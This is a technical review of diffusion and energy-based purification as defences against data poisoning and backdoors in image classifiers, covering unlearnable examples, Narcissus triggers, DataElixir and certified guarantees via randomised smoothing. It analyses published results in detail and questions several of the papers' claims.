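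Jiang and colleagues changed the purification procedure to work with a small, unlabelled and imperfectly matched collection of training images. They add noise as usual, but steer the denoising to keep the result close to the input image. They measure closeness pixel by pixel and with a neural network whose features approximate how similar two images look to a person. They report that this still works when the model's training images differ greatly from the clean data. The steering can supply detail that a mismatched model lacks, but it also pulls the result towards an input that contains the perturbation. Jiang and colleagues also found that several passes with a little noise worked better than a single pass with a lot.

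### Training on a few clean images

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender has a small private stock of clean images from the same source as the training set. For CIFAR-10, they train the diffusion model in their purifier, ECLIPSE, from scratch on 2,000 images, equal to 4% of the dataset's size. The defender then purifies the training images in 100 steps, turns some of them grey and adds a little noise.

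When the test was repeated with different amounts of clean data against eight unlearnable-example attacks, average accuracy was 81.9% with 2% clean data, 83.8% with 4%, 83.2% with 6% and 80.8% with 8%. Most of the final drop came from SEP, which computes its perturbations from several saved stages of a network's training. Accuracy against SEP fell from 82.9% with 4% clean data to 65.5% with 8%.

Surprisingly, more clean data made the purifier worse, possibly because a better-trained denoiser reproduces its input more faithfully, including the poison. Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. They kept the clean data at 4% and halved the number of purification steps, which also preserves more of the input. The table shows how each change affected accuracy, in percentage points.

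| Attack | Accuracy with 4% clean data, 100 steps | Change with 8% clean data | Change with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | 82.9 | −17.3 | −27.8 |
| REM | 82.7 | −5.1 | −4.5 |
| EM | 82.8 | −4.7 | −5.6 |
| LSP | 84.6 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
| AR | 87.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| TAP | 86.1 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| URP | 87.0 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
| EFP | 77.2 | +3.2 | +4.1 |

Doubling the clean data had much the same effect as purifying less. Both changes lowered accuracy against the same four attacks and raised it against the other four, by similar amounts except for SEP. A gentler purifier leaves more useful detail in the images, which raises accuracy when the poison is easy to remove, but it also leaves more of any poison that is hard to remove. SEP's poison is plausibly of the latter kind, because Wang and colleagues found that the perturbations remaining after the diffusion stage closely resembled features of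 the clean images.

Better training does not always make a diffusion model preserve poison. Against EM, which makes images so easy to fit that the network learns nothing useful from them, Dolatabadi and colleagues reached 91% accuracy with a diffusion model trained on all of clean CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues' diffusion stage, trained on 4% and used without the grey images and extra noise, reached only 27%. The two groups generated the attack separately, so their versions may differ, but a gap this large suggests that a well-trained denoiser can be much better at removing a perturbation. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not test SEP.

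The ECLIPSE paper lists the same accuracies for AVATAR, Dolatabadi and colleagues' purifier, as for ECLIPSE's own diffusion stage on all eight attacks. Wang and colleagues apparently ran AVATAR with the diffusion model trained on 4% of the data, so the comparison does not show how well AVATAR would do with a fully trained model.

Wang and colleagues copy their set of 2,000 images four times and train on all five sets. They report that this raises average accuracy from 82.7% to 83.8%, with gains of 4.5 points against EM and 4.9 against SEP, and suggest that a larger volume of data may help the model learn the distribution. But their algorithm picks training images at random, so copying every image equally often doesn't change any image's probability of being picked and in principle should have no effect. The gains may be chance differences between training runs, and the paper doesn't report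 how much these vary. If chance can move the SEP result by 5 points, then the differences between 2%, 4% and 6% clean data are also too small to trust, though the 17-point fall at 8% is harder to explain by chance.

Wang and colleagues chose copying because the usual ways of enlarging a dataset had failed against SEP, including cropping, flipping, rotation and mixup, which blends two images into one. They suspect that such changes distort the distribution the denoiser is supposed to learn. This is plausible for rotation and blending but less so for flipping, since a mirrored photograph of a ship still looks ordinary. Another possible explanation is that altered images, unlike copies, give the model something new to learn from. When the amount of data was varied, additional images weakened the protection against SEP.

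Most defenders can obtain a large public dataset more easily than 2,000 verified images from the same source. Wang and colleagues call a matching distribution crucial, but the ImageNet results above suggest that a purifier can work without one. Neither group compared the two approaches directly.

### Training on poisoned images

A defender with no trusted images could train the purifier on the suspect dataset. Bhat and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, using "fully poisoned" data to train the purifier. Every image in that data carried its own class's Narcissus trigger, as in the EBM experiment of Pooladzandi and colleagues, so it contained ten triggers and no clean images. The classifier's training set was poisoned in the usual way, with one trigger on a small share of the images. The table gives average poison success, with the worst class in brackets, and then clean accuracy,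 all in per cent.

| Purifier | Trigger strength in its training data | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | None | 1.6 (3) / 91.4 | 8.7 (23) / 88.2 |
| EBM | 8/255 | 1.6 (3) / 91.1 | 5.4 (12) / 87.6 |
| EBM | 16/255 | 1.3 (3) / 90.8 | 17.7 (44) / 85.6 |
| Diffusion | None | 2.6 (13) / 91.5 | 4.6 (13) / 90.3 |
| Diffusion | 8/255 | 1.7 (3) / 89.0 | 4.8 (11) / 85.2 |
| Diffusion | 16/255 | 1.6 (3) / 88.0 | 2.9 (6) / 83.7 |

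Poison in the purifier's training data did little damage to protection except when both the EBM's training data and the attack used triggers of 16/255. The attack then succeeded 17.7% of the time on average, up from 8.7% without poison in the EBM's training data, and 44% of the time in the worst class. The EBM had probably learned to treat such strong triggers as a normal part of an image. However, the evidence for an increase is weaker than the averages suggest, because success varied so much between classes that the difference is less than twice its standard error, if the two sets of results are independent. The same caution applies to the apparent improvement from 8.7% to 5.4% when the EBM had trained on weaker triggers.

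With the diffusion model, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 6.6 points. Bhat and colleagues take the low attack success as a sign that the models learn the underlying clean distribution despite the poison. The loss of accuracy doesn't fit that explanation well, because a model that had learned the clean distribution should purify as well as one trained on clean images. The low attack success is also surprising. After 75 steps of noise, a trigger of 8/255 is still strong enough for an ideal observer to detect, so an ideal denoiser trained on triggered images would restore it. The trained network evidently did not restore it in a form that the classifier could learn. It may have altered the images more heavily overall, which would lower both attack success and accuracy.

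Pooladzandi and colleagues also found signs of a weaker defense at the lower strength in transfer learning with full retraining, where the victim is more vulnerable. Replacing the EBM trained on clean CIFAR-10 with their fully poisoned EBM raised the attack's success rate from 6% to 16% in the worst class and from 2.0% to 3.7% on average.

These tests are much harsher than what most defenders face. A standard backdoor or targeted attack alters 1% of the dataset, so a purifier trained on that dataset would learn mainly from clean images. A defender who fears such an attack and has no better data could therefore reasonably train an EBM on the suspect dataset.

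Purification was less effective when every image used to train the purifier carried a perturbation, as unlearnable examples do. The purifier that Dolatabadi and colleagues trained on TAP images raised accuracy to only 35% when removing TAP itself. Against the other six attacks, accuracy was 60% to 76%, compared with 86% to 92% for the purifier trained on clean CIFAR-10. The model may have learned TAP's perturbation as a normal feature of images and added traces of it to everything it cleaned. Dolatabadi and colleagues consider this case too extreme to matter in practice, because data owners would have to perturb nearly all the images on the web to leave no clean ones for training.

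### Downloading a purifier

Many defenders will use an existing purifier instead of training their own, because a large diffusion model can take weeks to train and free models are easy to find. Dolatabadi and colleagues downloaded several of their models, and Hong and colleagues also used an existing model for their guarantee. A defender who does this has to trust whoever made the model.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the purifier itself. The tampered model cleans ordinary images normally but fails to protect the classifier when an image carries the attacker's pattern. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the classifier got about one in nine of these images wrong with an untampered purifier and about four in five wrong with a tampered one. The attack also worked on several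 classifiers that were not used to prepare it, though much less well on a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. Tampering also sharply reduced the accuracy that a diffusion denoiser could guarantee on images carrying the pattern.

Ordinary checks would not reveal that a downloaded model had been tampered with. With the tampered models, accuracy fell by less than half a point on clean CIFAR-10 images and by about three points at most on images perturbed by standard attacks.

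Li and colleagues tested purification on images given to an already trained classifier, so their figures do not apply directly to cleaning training data. To exploit a purifier that cleans training data, an attacker would have to tamper with it and also get images with the matching pattern into the training set. An attacker who did both could do serious harm, because the purifier would leave those poisons in place while removing others, and the defender would still see good results.

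Training one's own purifier on public images removes the need to trust a downloaded model, but some risk remains. Li and colleagues also consider an attacker who does not tamper with the model but poisons a small part of the data the victim uses to adapt it. The reassuring results for purifiers trained on fully poisoned data do not cover this attack, because Narcissus computes its triggers to mislead a classifier, not to change how a purifier behaves.

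## Handling larger, more numerous and visible perturbations

Most of the results so far are for triggers of at most 8/255 on 1% of the training set. Bhat and colleagues also tested Narcissus at 16/255, where the trigger starts to become visible, and on 10% of the data. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, or 10% of the training set, so at that rate every image of the target class carries the trigger.

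A single purifier was not always enough in these tests. With triggers of 8/255 on 10% of the data, the attack succeeded on 52% of triggered images after EBM purification and on 6% after diffusion. With triggers of 16/255 on 10% of the data, it succeeded on 78% after EBM purification and on 69% after diffusion.

### Why more poisons get through

With the perturbation size held at 8/255, poisoning 10% of the training data instead of 1% raised the attack's success against the EBM from 1.6% to 52%, and to 99.9% in the worst class. If the EBM had erased the trigger, the number of poisoned images would not matter. The EBM must therefore leave a remnant that a network fails to learn from 500 images but can learn from 5,000.

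Averaging over ten times as many images reduces the random noise by a further factor of about three. The target class also has no trigger-free images left, so nothing forces the network to learn what the class looks like without the trigger. At test time the attacker adds the trigger at full strength, so even a weak response to what remains of the trigger after purification can be enough for the attack to succeed.

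Poisoning more of the data makes the attack less stealthy. Without a defence, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% with 1% poison to 84.6% with 10%. The target class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a nine-point drop is about what you would expect if the network could hardly recognise that class without the trigger. A defender who checked each class's accuracy on trusted images would notice the drop.

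### Why the EBM keeps more of a large perturbation

Bhat and colleagues compared the two purifiers on a trigger enlarged to 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range. The EBM preserved the picture well, even over 500 steps, but removed the trigger poorly. Diffusion degraded the trigger more in 75 steps, but it also degraded the picture.

A weak perturbation changes the image only slightly, and the Langevin steps replace the altered details. A strong one may leave the altered image near a local energy minimum, and the chain then settles around that version. The chain's tendency to stay close to the starting image, which preserves the picture's content, would then preserve the trigger too.

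Diffusion adds the same noise whatever the perturbation, so hiding a larger one takes more steps. By the one-step noising formula, hiding a 16/255 perturbation as well as 75 steps hide an 8/255 one requires halving the ratio of image strength to noise. The linear schedule reaches that ratio at about 148 steps, so doubling the perturbation roughly doubles the number of steps. At 148 steps the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.25, and the denoiser has to generate more of the image.

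### Three ways to combine the purifiers

Bhat and colleagues tried three combinations:

- **EBM, then diffusion.** Each image goes through 150 Langevin steps, then through 75 steps of noising and denoising.
- **Alternating rounds.** Each image goes through 10 Langevin steps and 50 diffusion steps, and the defender repeats the pair five times.
- **Selective purification.** The EBM only ranks the images by energy. The defender purifies the half with the highest energy, using 125 diffusion steps, and leaves the other half as it is.

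Each cell below gives average poison success, with the worst class in brackets, then clean accuracy, all in per cent.

| Defence | 8/255 on 10% | 16/255 on 1% | 16/255 on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 (100) / 84.6 | 83.6 (97) / 93.7 | 99.4 (100) / 84.6 |
| EBM | 52.5 (100) / 86.1 | 7.4 (17) / 85.6 | 77.5 (91) / 78.8 |
| Diffusion | 6.4 (16) / 85.9 | 5.2 (13) / 86.2 | 69.4 (89) / 83.6 |
| EBM, then diffusion | 10.4 (27) / 88.2 | 5.2 (10) / 86.0 | 63.0 (87) / 83.1 |
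| Alternating rounds | 3.8 (8) / 85.6 | 5.0 (11) / 85.8 | 53.8 (81) / 83.9 |
| Selective purification | 6.5 (19) / 86.1 | 5.7 (16) / 90.5 | 69.1 (88) / 85.5 |

No defence works in the hardest case, where the attack still succeeds on 54% of triggered images even after alternating rounds. With FrieNDs, which adds noise to each image, it succeeds on 71%, about the same as with diffusion alone, so a single purifier no longer has an advantage over FrieNDs. With 8/255 perturbations on 10% of images, the best older defence is JPEG compression at quality 25, which leaves the attack succeeding 17% of the time.

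Running the EBM and then diffusion brings little benefit. The table does not support the paper's claim that this improves on either method alone. Success was higher than with diffusion alone in the first column, equal in the second and lower in the third, and the spread between classes is wide enough to explain both differences.

Alternating rounds did best on average in all three columns, though only the gain in the hardest case is too large to be easily explained by chance. Repetition may help because, in the one-dimensional model of the denoiser, several light passes remove more of a moderately unusual pattern than one long pass does, with nearly the same loss of ordinary content. Along a direction in which natural images have a standard deviation of 0.25, a single pass of 125 steps retains 26% of a perturbation, while five passes of 50 steps retain 14%. Along a direction with a standard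 deviation of 1, where much of the picture's broad content lies, they retain 85% and 86%. Jiang and colleagues also found that repeated light passes worked better on unlearnable examples. In this model the diffusion rounds alone produce the benefit, and the results table has no run of five diffusion rounds without the EBM, so it is unclear what the Langevin steps add.

Selective purification had an accuracy of 90.5% at 16/255 on 1%, compared with about 86% for the other purifiers. Part of that lead probably comes from the settings. Only 1% of the images differ between an attack at 8/255 and one at 16/255, and JPEG at a fixed quality gave the same accuracy in both cases. Yet accuracy with the EBM fell from 91.4% at 8/255 to 85.6% at 16/255, which suggests that it ran for more steps against the larger trigger. In the separate experiment on training ranges, diffusion with 100 steps on every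 image reached 90.6% accuracy and 5.6% poison success against the same kind of attack, practically the same as selective purification. The classifiers may have been trained differently, but the case for selecting images is weaker than it appears from the table.

Bhat and colleagues also used a search to choose the number of rounds and the share of images to purify because, they write, they had little intuition for either. They ran the search on Narcissus with a small, fast-training network, then reported results on the same attack. A purifier is supposed to work without knowledge of the attack, and there is no evidence here that the two combinations do. The researchers kept both out of their main results. A defender who expects Gradient Matching, or a trigger unlike the one in Narcissus, cannot assume that the same settings will work well.

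### Poisons below the energy cut

Selective purification leaves a poison untouched if its energy falls in the lower half. If a share m of the poisons falls there, 500m poisons stay at full strength when the attacker alters 1% of the training data, and 5,000m when the attacker alters 10%. If energy were unrelated to poisoning, m would be one half, and 2,500 poisons would remain intact at 10%.

The ranking evidently does much better than that. At 8/255, 500 intact poisons are enough for 40% attack success without a defence, so 2,500 should produce a strong backdoor. But attack success after selective purification was only 6.5%, almost the same as after purifying everything, so most poisons must have ranked high enough to be purified.

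The number of poisons an attacker needs below the median energy depends on the attack. The original, stronger Narcissus succeeded with 25 poisons, which is only 5% of 500. Some images are also more likely than others to stay below the median. A plain picture, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky, may start with such low energy that the trigger does not raise it above the median.

The ranking is also reliable only if the EBM has not learned the trigger. When Pooladzandi and colleagues trained an EBM on fully poisoned data, it gave poisoned and clean images similar energies, so it would be a poor guide to which images to purify. A defender who can train the EBM only on suspect data should purify every image.

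### Visible triggers and wrong labels

Older backdoor attacks do not keep to the usual perturbation bound of 8/255. BadNets, the first well-known one, stamps a small pattern, such as a 3-by-3-pixel white square, in the corner of an image. Turning a black pixel white changes it by about 32 times the bound. The attacker usually takes images from other classes and relabels them as the target class. A purifier that keeps every label would leave a picture of a bird labelled "aeroplane" even if it removed the square perfectly.

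Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, use diffusion to find the altered images as well as to clean them, and then correct their labels. Their method, DataElixir, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset. It learns the backdoor, so it will respond to the trigger.
2. Put each image through five rounds of noising and denoising, with 150 steps each. Keep the images from the last ten denoising steps of every round, which gives 50 candidates, and have the classifier label them all.
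3. Look for changes of label. An image is suspicious if the second most common label occurs at least five times among its candidates. It counts as poisoned if the candidates agree on a label other than the given one, and as clean if they all agree with the given one.
4. Find the target class. Its flagged images are numerous and turn into many different classes once the trigger is gone, whereas other classes have only a few false alarms.
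5. Replace the flagged images of the target class. The method ranks each image's candidates by their distance from the original, in structure and in the classifier's features, and takes one far along the ranking, at the 80% mark. The new label is the one on which the candidates agree. Where they disagree, a second classifier, trained on the data cleaned so far, helps to decide.

DataElixir leaves all other images unchanged, which helps explain the high accuracy. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poison rate, average attack success fell from 97% to 1.5%. The highest remaining rate was 4.6%, for an attack with smooth, low-frequency triggers, which denoisers tend to keep. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly above the 93.1% without a defence. DataElixir changed the labels of 97.9% of the poisons and 1.3% of the clean images. Across seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet, success fell from 98% to 0.8%.

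When Zhou and colleagues replaced their rule for choosing among candidates with a simpler baseline, attack success rose by 98 percentage points. The diffusion model's training data mattered less. A model trained on ImageNet did almost as well as one trained on clean CIFAR-10, and one trained on celebrity faces lowered accuracy by a few points.

When its diffusion model was trained on data poisoned by BadNets, DataElixir failed against BadNets, which had a 99.8% attack success rate, although it still removed four other triggers. Purifiers trained on Narcissus triggers, by contrast, mostly kept working against Narcissus. A small square in a fixed corner is probably much easier for a denoiser to learn and redraw than a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

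DataElixir relies on labels changing when the trigger is removed, so it does not replace a purifier against clean-label poisons. A picture of a bird with a Narcissus trigger and the label "bird" is still a bird after cleaning, so the method would probably classify it as clean and return it with the trigger in place. One attack in the tests did use correct labels, and DataElixir cut its success from 99% to 1.9%, but that attack distorts its images so that a network misclassifies them. Zhou and colleagues count a poison as detected when its label changes, and report a detection rate of 92.8% for this attack. Because the original labels were correct, each detection gave an image a wrong label.

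Clean-label attackers can also target defenders who enlarge a small dataset with generated images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who puts the trigger into the internal representation from which Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, produces the picture. They report that the attack is highly robust against leading defences. The generator's remaining denoising steps make the trigger less visible and probably more like ordinary image content, which could also make it harder for a diffusion purifier to remove.

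DataElixir remains a standard reference for cleaning a dataset by diffusion, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) uses it as the example of this approach. Several newer purifiers for visible triggers instead clean the inputs of a model that already has a backdoor. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, blur each test image and rebuild it with a text-to-image model, guided by a list of the objects that a separate tagging model recognises in the original. With this method, average attack success was between 1% and 3% on three datasets. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, paint over each region of the image in turn to see whether the classifier's answer changes, then repaint only the regions that changed it.

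Yu and colleagues also ran DataElixir on test images. Attacks still succeeded 1.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, 13.6% on a set of traffic signs and 34.4% on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes. On those photographs, an attack that blends a faint noise pattern into the whole image still succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute the failures to poisoned images that DataElixir does not detect and therefore never purifies. The results show how much a selective purifier depends on its detector, whether that detector uses energies or label changes. They do not measure how well DataElixir cleans a training set, where it can also correct labels and retrain the classifier.

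## Obtaining a provable guarantee by denoising the training set

The experiments described so far show that purification stops particular attacks, but an untested attack might still succeed. A certificate covers untested attacks too, by proving that no perturbation of the training set below a certain size could have changed the model's prediction on a given test image. Hong and colleagues obtain certificates by noising and denoising the training set thousands of times, training a classifier on each version and taking a vote over their predictions. The proof relies on randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed to defend models against perturbed test images.

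### Randomised smoothing

Given any classifier f and a test image x, the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, classifies each copy with f and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large a perturbation to x must be before it can change this answer. They measure size by the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

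Suppose that f gives the leading class for a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes cannot change. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ, because the shift then carries as many copies as possible across it. Even then, the leading class keeps a share of

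$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This share stays above one half, and the vote stays the same, as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof holds for any function f, even a random one. Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is the largest radius anyone can certify from the vote shares alone. For any longer δ, some classifier has the same vote shares but changes its answer.

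The defender can only estimate p from a finite number of votes, so the formula uses a lower confidence bound on p. If 1,000 votes all agree, the bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.993 and the radius is about 2.5σ. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is only 3.2σ.

A large radius also requires f to classify noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images, while Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem allows this because the denoiser and classifier together are also a function. For perturbations with a norm of up to 0.5, Carlini and colleagues certified correct answers on 71% of ImageNet test images, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

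### Moving the noise to the training set

A targeted attack changes the training set and leaves the test image unchanged. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proposed treating training and prediction as a single function that takes a training set and returns a label for one test image. The smoothing theorem applies to this function too, so adding noise to the training set gives a radius for changes to that set.

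Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed this idea for neural networks by training up to 1,000 classifiers on differently noised copies of the data. Their classifiers learned from noisy images and then did badly on clean test images. To reduce the mismatch, they gave each classifier its own fixed noise pattern and added it to every test image. Hong and colleagues avoid the mismatch by removing the noise from the training images with an existing diffusion model. Their procedure is as follows:

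1. Choose σ and find the diffusion step at which (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ = σ², so that the ratio of noise to image is σ.
2. Add fresh noise to every training image at that level and denoise it.
3. Train a classifier on the result and record its answer for the test image.
4. Repeat the previous two steps many times, for example 1,000 or more.
5. Pick the leading class from a small batch of votes, then use a larger batch to compute a lower bound p on its probability.
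6. If p is above one half, return that class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The same classifiers can vote on every test image. Defenders do not need the clean training set, because the radius is measured from the poisoned set they already have. If the clean set lies within that radius, training on it would have produced the same vote.

The proof doesn't rely on the denoiser, which makes the classifiers more accurate and so more likely to agree. But the proof requires that the suspect images affect the classifiers only through their noisy versions. A diffusion model trained on the suspect dataset would break this condition, because its weights would depend on the images without the added noise.

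Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers for the certificates. Each took 15 seconds to train on an A100 graphics processor, and the total was 1.7 days. Their accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with the most noise.

### How small the certified radius is

With σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. Reaching that bound takes about 9,930 of 10,000 votes at 99.9% confidence. The radius applies to the whole dataset, so the perturbations to all the poisoned images must together fit within it.

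Hong and colleagues define the distance between two datasets as the sum of the norms of the perturbations across all images. But the theorem treats the dataset as one long list of numbers, so the norm of the combined change is the square root of the sum of the squared norms, as Weber and colleagues state it. The plain sum is never smaller than this, so a guarantee based on the plain sum is still valid but covers fewer attacks than the theorem allows. The table gives both figures for pixel values between 0 and 1, assuming the attacker uses the full bound at every pixel.

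| Perturbed images | Joint norm | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|
| One image, 8/255 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| One image, 16/255 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 500 images, 8/255 | 39 | 869 |
| 500 images, 16/255 | 78 | 1,739 |

A radius of 0.58 does not cover even one poisoned image at the standard bound of 8/255. The full attack at 16/255 is about 134 times the radius. If the attacker divided the certified amount equally among 500 images, each colour value could change by only about an eighth of one brightness level out of 255.

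The gap may be twice as wide, depending on the pixel scale. Hong and colleagues convert perturbation bounds on a scale from 0 to 1, but their diffusion model uses pixels from −1 to 1, and the 2024 version of the paper does not state which scale σ refers to. If σ refers to the scale from −1 to 1, the joint norm of the attack is 156 instead of 78.

They also describe the level of protection that defeats most attacks as a weak guarantee against an ℓ∞ norm of 2, meaning a change of up to 2/255 per pixel. That change has a norm of 0.43 for one image, which is within the radius in the example, but 9.7 for 500 images, which is far outside it.

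More computation cannot raise the certified norm to 78. With σ at 0.25, that would take at least 10^20,000 unanimous votes. With 10,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be about 24, which is 24 times the whole pixel range, and that much noise would destroy the images.

### Tests against real attacks

Hong and colleagues also tested denoising as a practical defence, using one denoised training set and one training run per attack. They ran seven attacks 100 times each at every noise level. Four were targeted: Gradient Matching, Bullseye Polytope and two older transfer-learning attacks, Poison Frogs and Convex Polytope. The other three were backdoors. The attacker altered up to 1% of the training set, changing each pixel by at most 16/255 or keeping the perturbation within a comparable ℓ2 norm.

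In transfer learning, light denoising (σ = 0.1) cut the success rate of the targeted attacks to between 0 and 4%, even when the attacker knew the victim's network. Without a defence, Bullseye Polytope had succeeded every time. Accuracy fell only from about 93.6% to 93.3%. The two backdoor attacks in this setting succeeded at most 7% of the time without a defence, so they are a weak test of denoising.

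Training from scratch was harder to protect. The table shows attack success and then clean accuracy, both in per cent, for attackers who knew the victim's network. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that also works by matching gradients.

| Attack and type of bound | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Matching, per pixel | 65 / 92.3 | 9 / 86.5 | 3 / 71.9 | 9 / 46.0 |
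| Gradient Matching, ℓ2 | 71 / 92.2 | 54 / 86.4 | 10 / 72.3 | 11 / 46.7 |
| Sleeper Agent, per pixel | 35 / 92.4 | 17 / 86.1 | 8 / 73.0 | 9.5 / 47.0 |
| Sleeper Agent, ℓ2 | 40.5 / 92.4 | 66.5 / 84.4 | 19.5 / 71.8 | 13 / 46.8 |

The 3% success rate of Gradient Matching at σ = 0.25 is no more than ordinary mistakes would produce at 72% accuracy. The rise to 9% at σ = 0.5 is probably also due more to poor accuracy than to the attack becoming effective again.

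The ℓ2 attacks are much more resistant to denoising. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit can make every perturbation that the per-pixel limit allows and also concentrate the change in fewer pixels. At σ = 0.1, Gradient Matching still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent succeeded more often than it did without a defence. Hong and colleagues do not explain this increase. They report success rates of 0 to 16% after denoising in their abstract, but in the 2024 tables all the attacks fall within that range only when σ is at least 0.5. At σ = 0.5, accuracy in this setting is about 47%.

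On Tiny ImageNet, denoising at σ = 0.1 cut the success rate of Poison Frogs from 79% to 3% and of Convex Polytope from 95% to about 15%, but Bullseye Polytope still succeeded every time. Hong and colleagues report that raising σ to 0.25 lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate to 10–15%.

Hong and colleagues' classifiers lose a surprising amount of accuracy when trained from scratch. Bhat and colleagues kept 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 75 diffusion steps, which add about as much noise as σ = 0.25 if σ refers to pixels from −1 to 1. Hong and colleagues probably lose more partly because they denoise with a single prediction, which gives blurrier images than the full chain of steps. Differences in how the two groups trained their classifiers may also contribute.

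### Recovering accuracy with a warm start

Hong and colleagues tried to regain accuracy by starting training from different weights. In one version, they trained a ResNet-18 on the suspect images for 10 passes and then on the denoised images for 30. This helped little. Under Gradient Matching, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.7% at σ = 0.25 but fell from 41.3% to 38.6% at σ = 1.

They also started from a network others had trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large photograph collection. Under Gradient Matching, using this network raised accuracy from 71.9% to 79.0% at σ = 0.25 and from 46.0% to 67.7% at σ = 0.5. Attack success was 0% and 5%, respectively. It did not help against Sleeper Agent, and it lowered accuracy by more than 20 points in the Bullseye Polytope tests.

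They write that the guarantee still holds after both changes because it does not depend on how the model is trained. This is true of the ImageNet network, whose weights are fixed in advance, but not of the other version, where each classifier starts from weights that depend on the suspect images without added noise. The vote is then no longer a function of the noisy dataset alone, so the smoothing theorem does not apply.

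### Comparison with other defences

The next table compares denoising with four other defences against attacks of up to 16/255. Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Defence | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient Matching | Sleeper Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, σ = 0.1 | 0 / 93.5 | 9 / 86.5 | 17 / 86.0 |
| DP-SGD | 7 / 93.9 | 4 / 76.0 | 5 / 74.8 |
| Adversarial training | 96 / 90.3 | 2 / 66.5 | 6 / 69.0 |
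| FrieNDs | 10 / 90.2 | 8 / 87.6 | 14 / 87.4 |
| Run-off election | – | 10 / 70.2 | 12 / 68.6 |

DP-SGD is the standard method of differentially private training. Adversarial training teaches the network to correctly classify images that have been slightly altered to mislead it. This training barely affected Bullseye Polytope, and Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because the poisons are already images of this kind.

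Denoising is clearly the best of these defences against Bullseye Polytope. But when the victim trains from scratch, FrieNDs has slightly lower attack success than denoising and about one point more accuracy on both attacks. The results therefore do not support the abstract's claim that denoising reduces attack success the most and preserves the most accuracy. Neither FrieNDs nor a single run of denoising has a certificate.

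Hong and colleagues also tested Deep k-NN, a filter that removes images whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space. It removed 431 of the Bullseye Polytope poisons, yet the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Against Gradient Matching, it removed only 31 poisons, along with 464 clean images, but the attack's success rate fell to 3%, lower than with denoising. EPIC's protection was also out of proportion to the number of poisons it removed.

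Run-off election has a different kind of certificate. The defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and has the classifiers vote, with a final round between the two leading classes. An altered image can affect only the classifier trained on its part, no matter how large the alteration is. Hong and colleagues used 250 classifiers, so an attacker who alters one image in each of 126 parts could control a majority. This certificate cannot cover 500 poisons either, but unlike the smoothing radius, it can cover unlimited changes to a few images.

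### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate covers only the vote of many classifiers, so a defender who denoises the data once and trains one network, as in all these attack tests, has no certificate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on experiments for this case, and they note that a single run stopped most of the attacks they tried.

They also limit their guarantee to targeted attacks, because a backdoor attacker changes the test image as well. Weber and colleagues show that a weaker guarantee still holds for backdoors. The theorem applies to any image the classifiers receive, including one with a trigger, so within the radius the vote on that image is the same as if the training set had been clean. This would help against Narcissus, since a model trained on clean data hardly responds to its trigger, but not against a trigger strong enough to fool such a model.

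This kind of certified protection was modest even against much weaker triggers. Weber and colleagues used CIFAR-10 triggers with a norm of 0.1, a thirty-fifth of the norm of a full 16/255 perturbation. Their classifiers correctly labelled 43% of the triggered images that had fooled an undefended model, but they could certify a correct answer for about 24%.

### Why attacks fail far outside the radius

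For test images, attacks come close to the limits that smoothing can prove. For example, Hong and colleagues say that if a model has a certified accuracy of 50%, a real attacker might reduce its actual accuracy to 55%. Poisoning attacks, however, often fail at perturbation sizes where Hong and colleagues can certify nothing. They suggest that existing attacks may use only a small part of what the perturbation bound allows, or that the certificate may be loose.

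There is evidence that the attacks in these tests are too weak. The attackers did not account for the denoiser when crafting their poisons. Random cropping and flipping lost most of their protective effect once Gradient Matching attackers accounted for them. Denoising is harder to optimise through, but the ℓ2 results show that an attacker with more freedom can already defeat light denoising.

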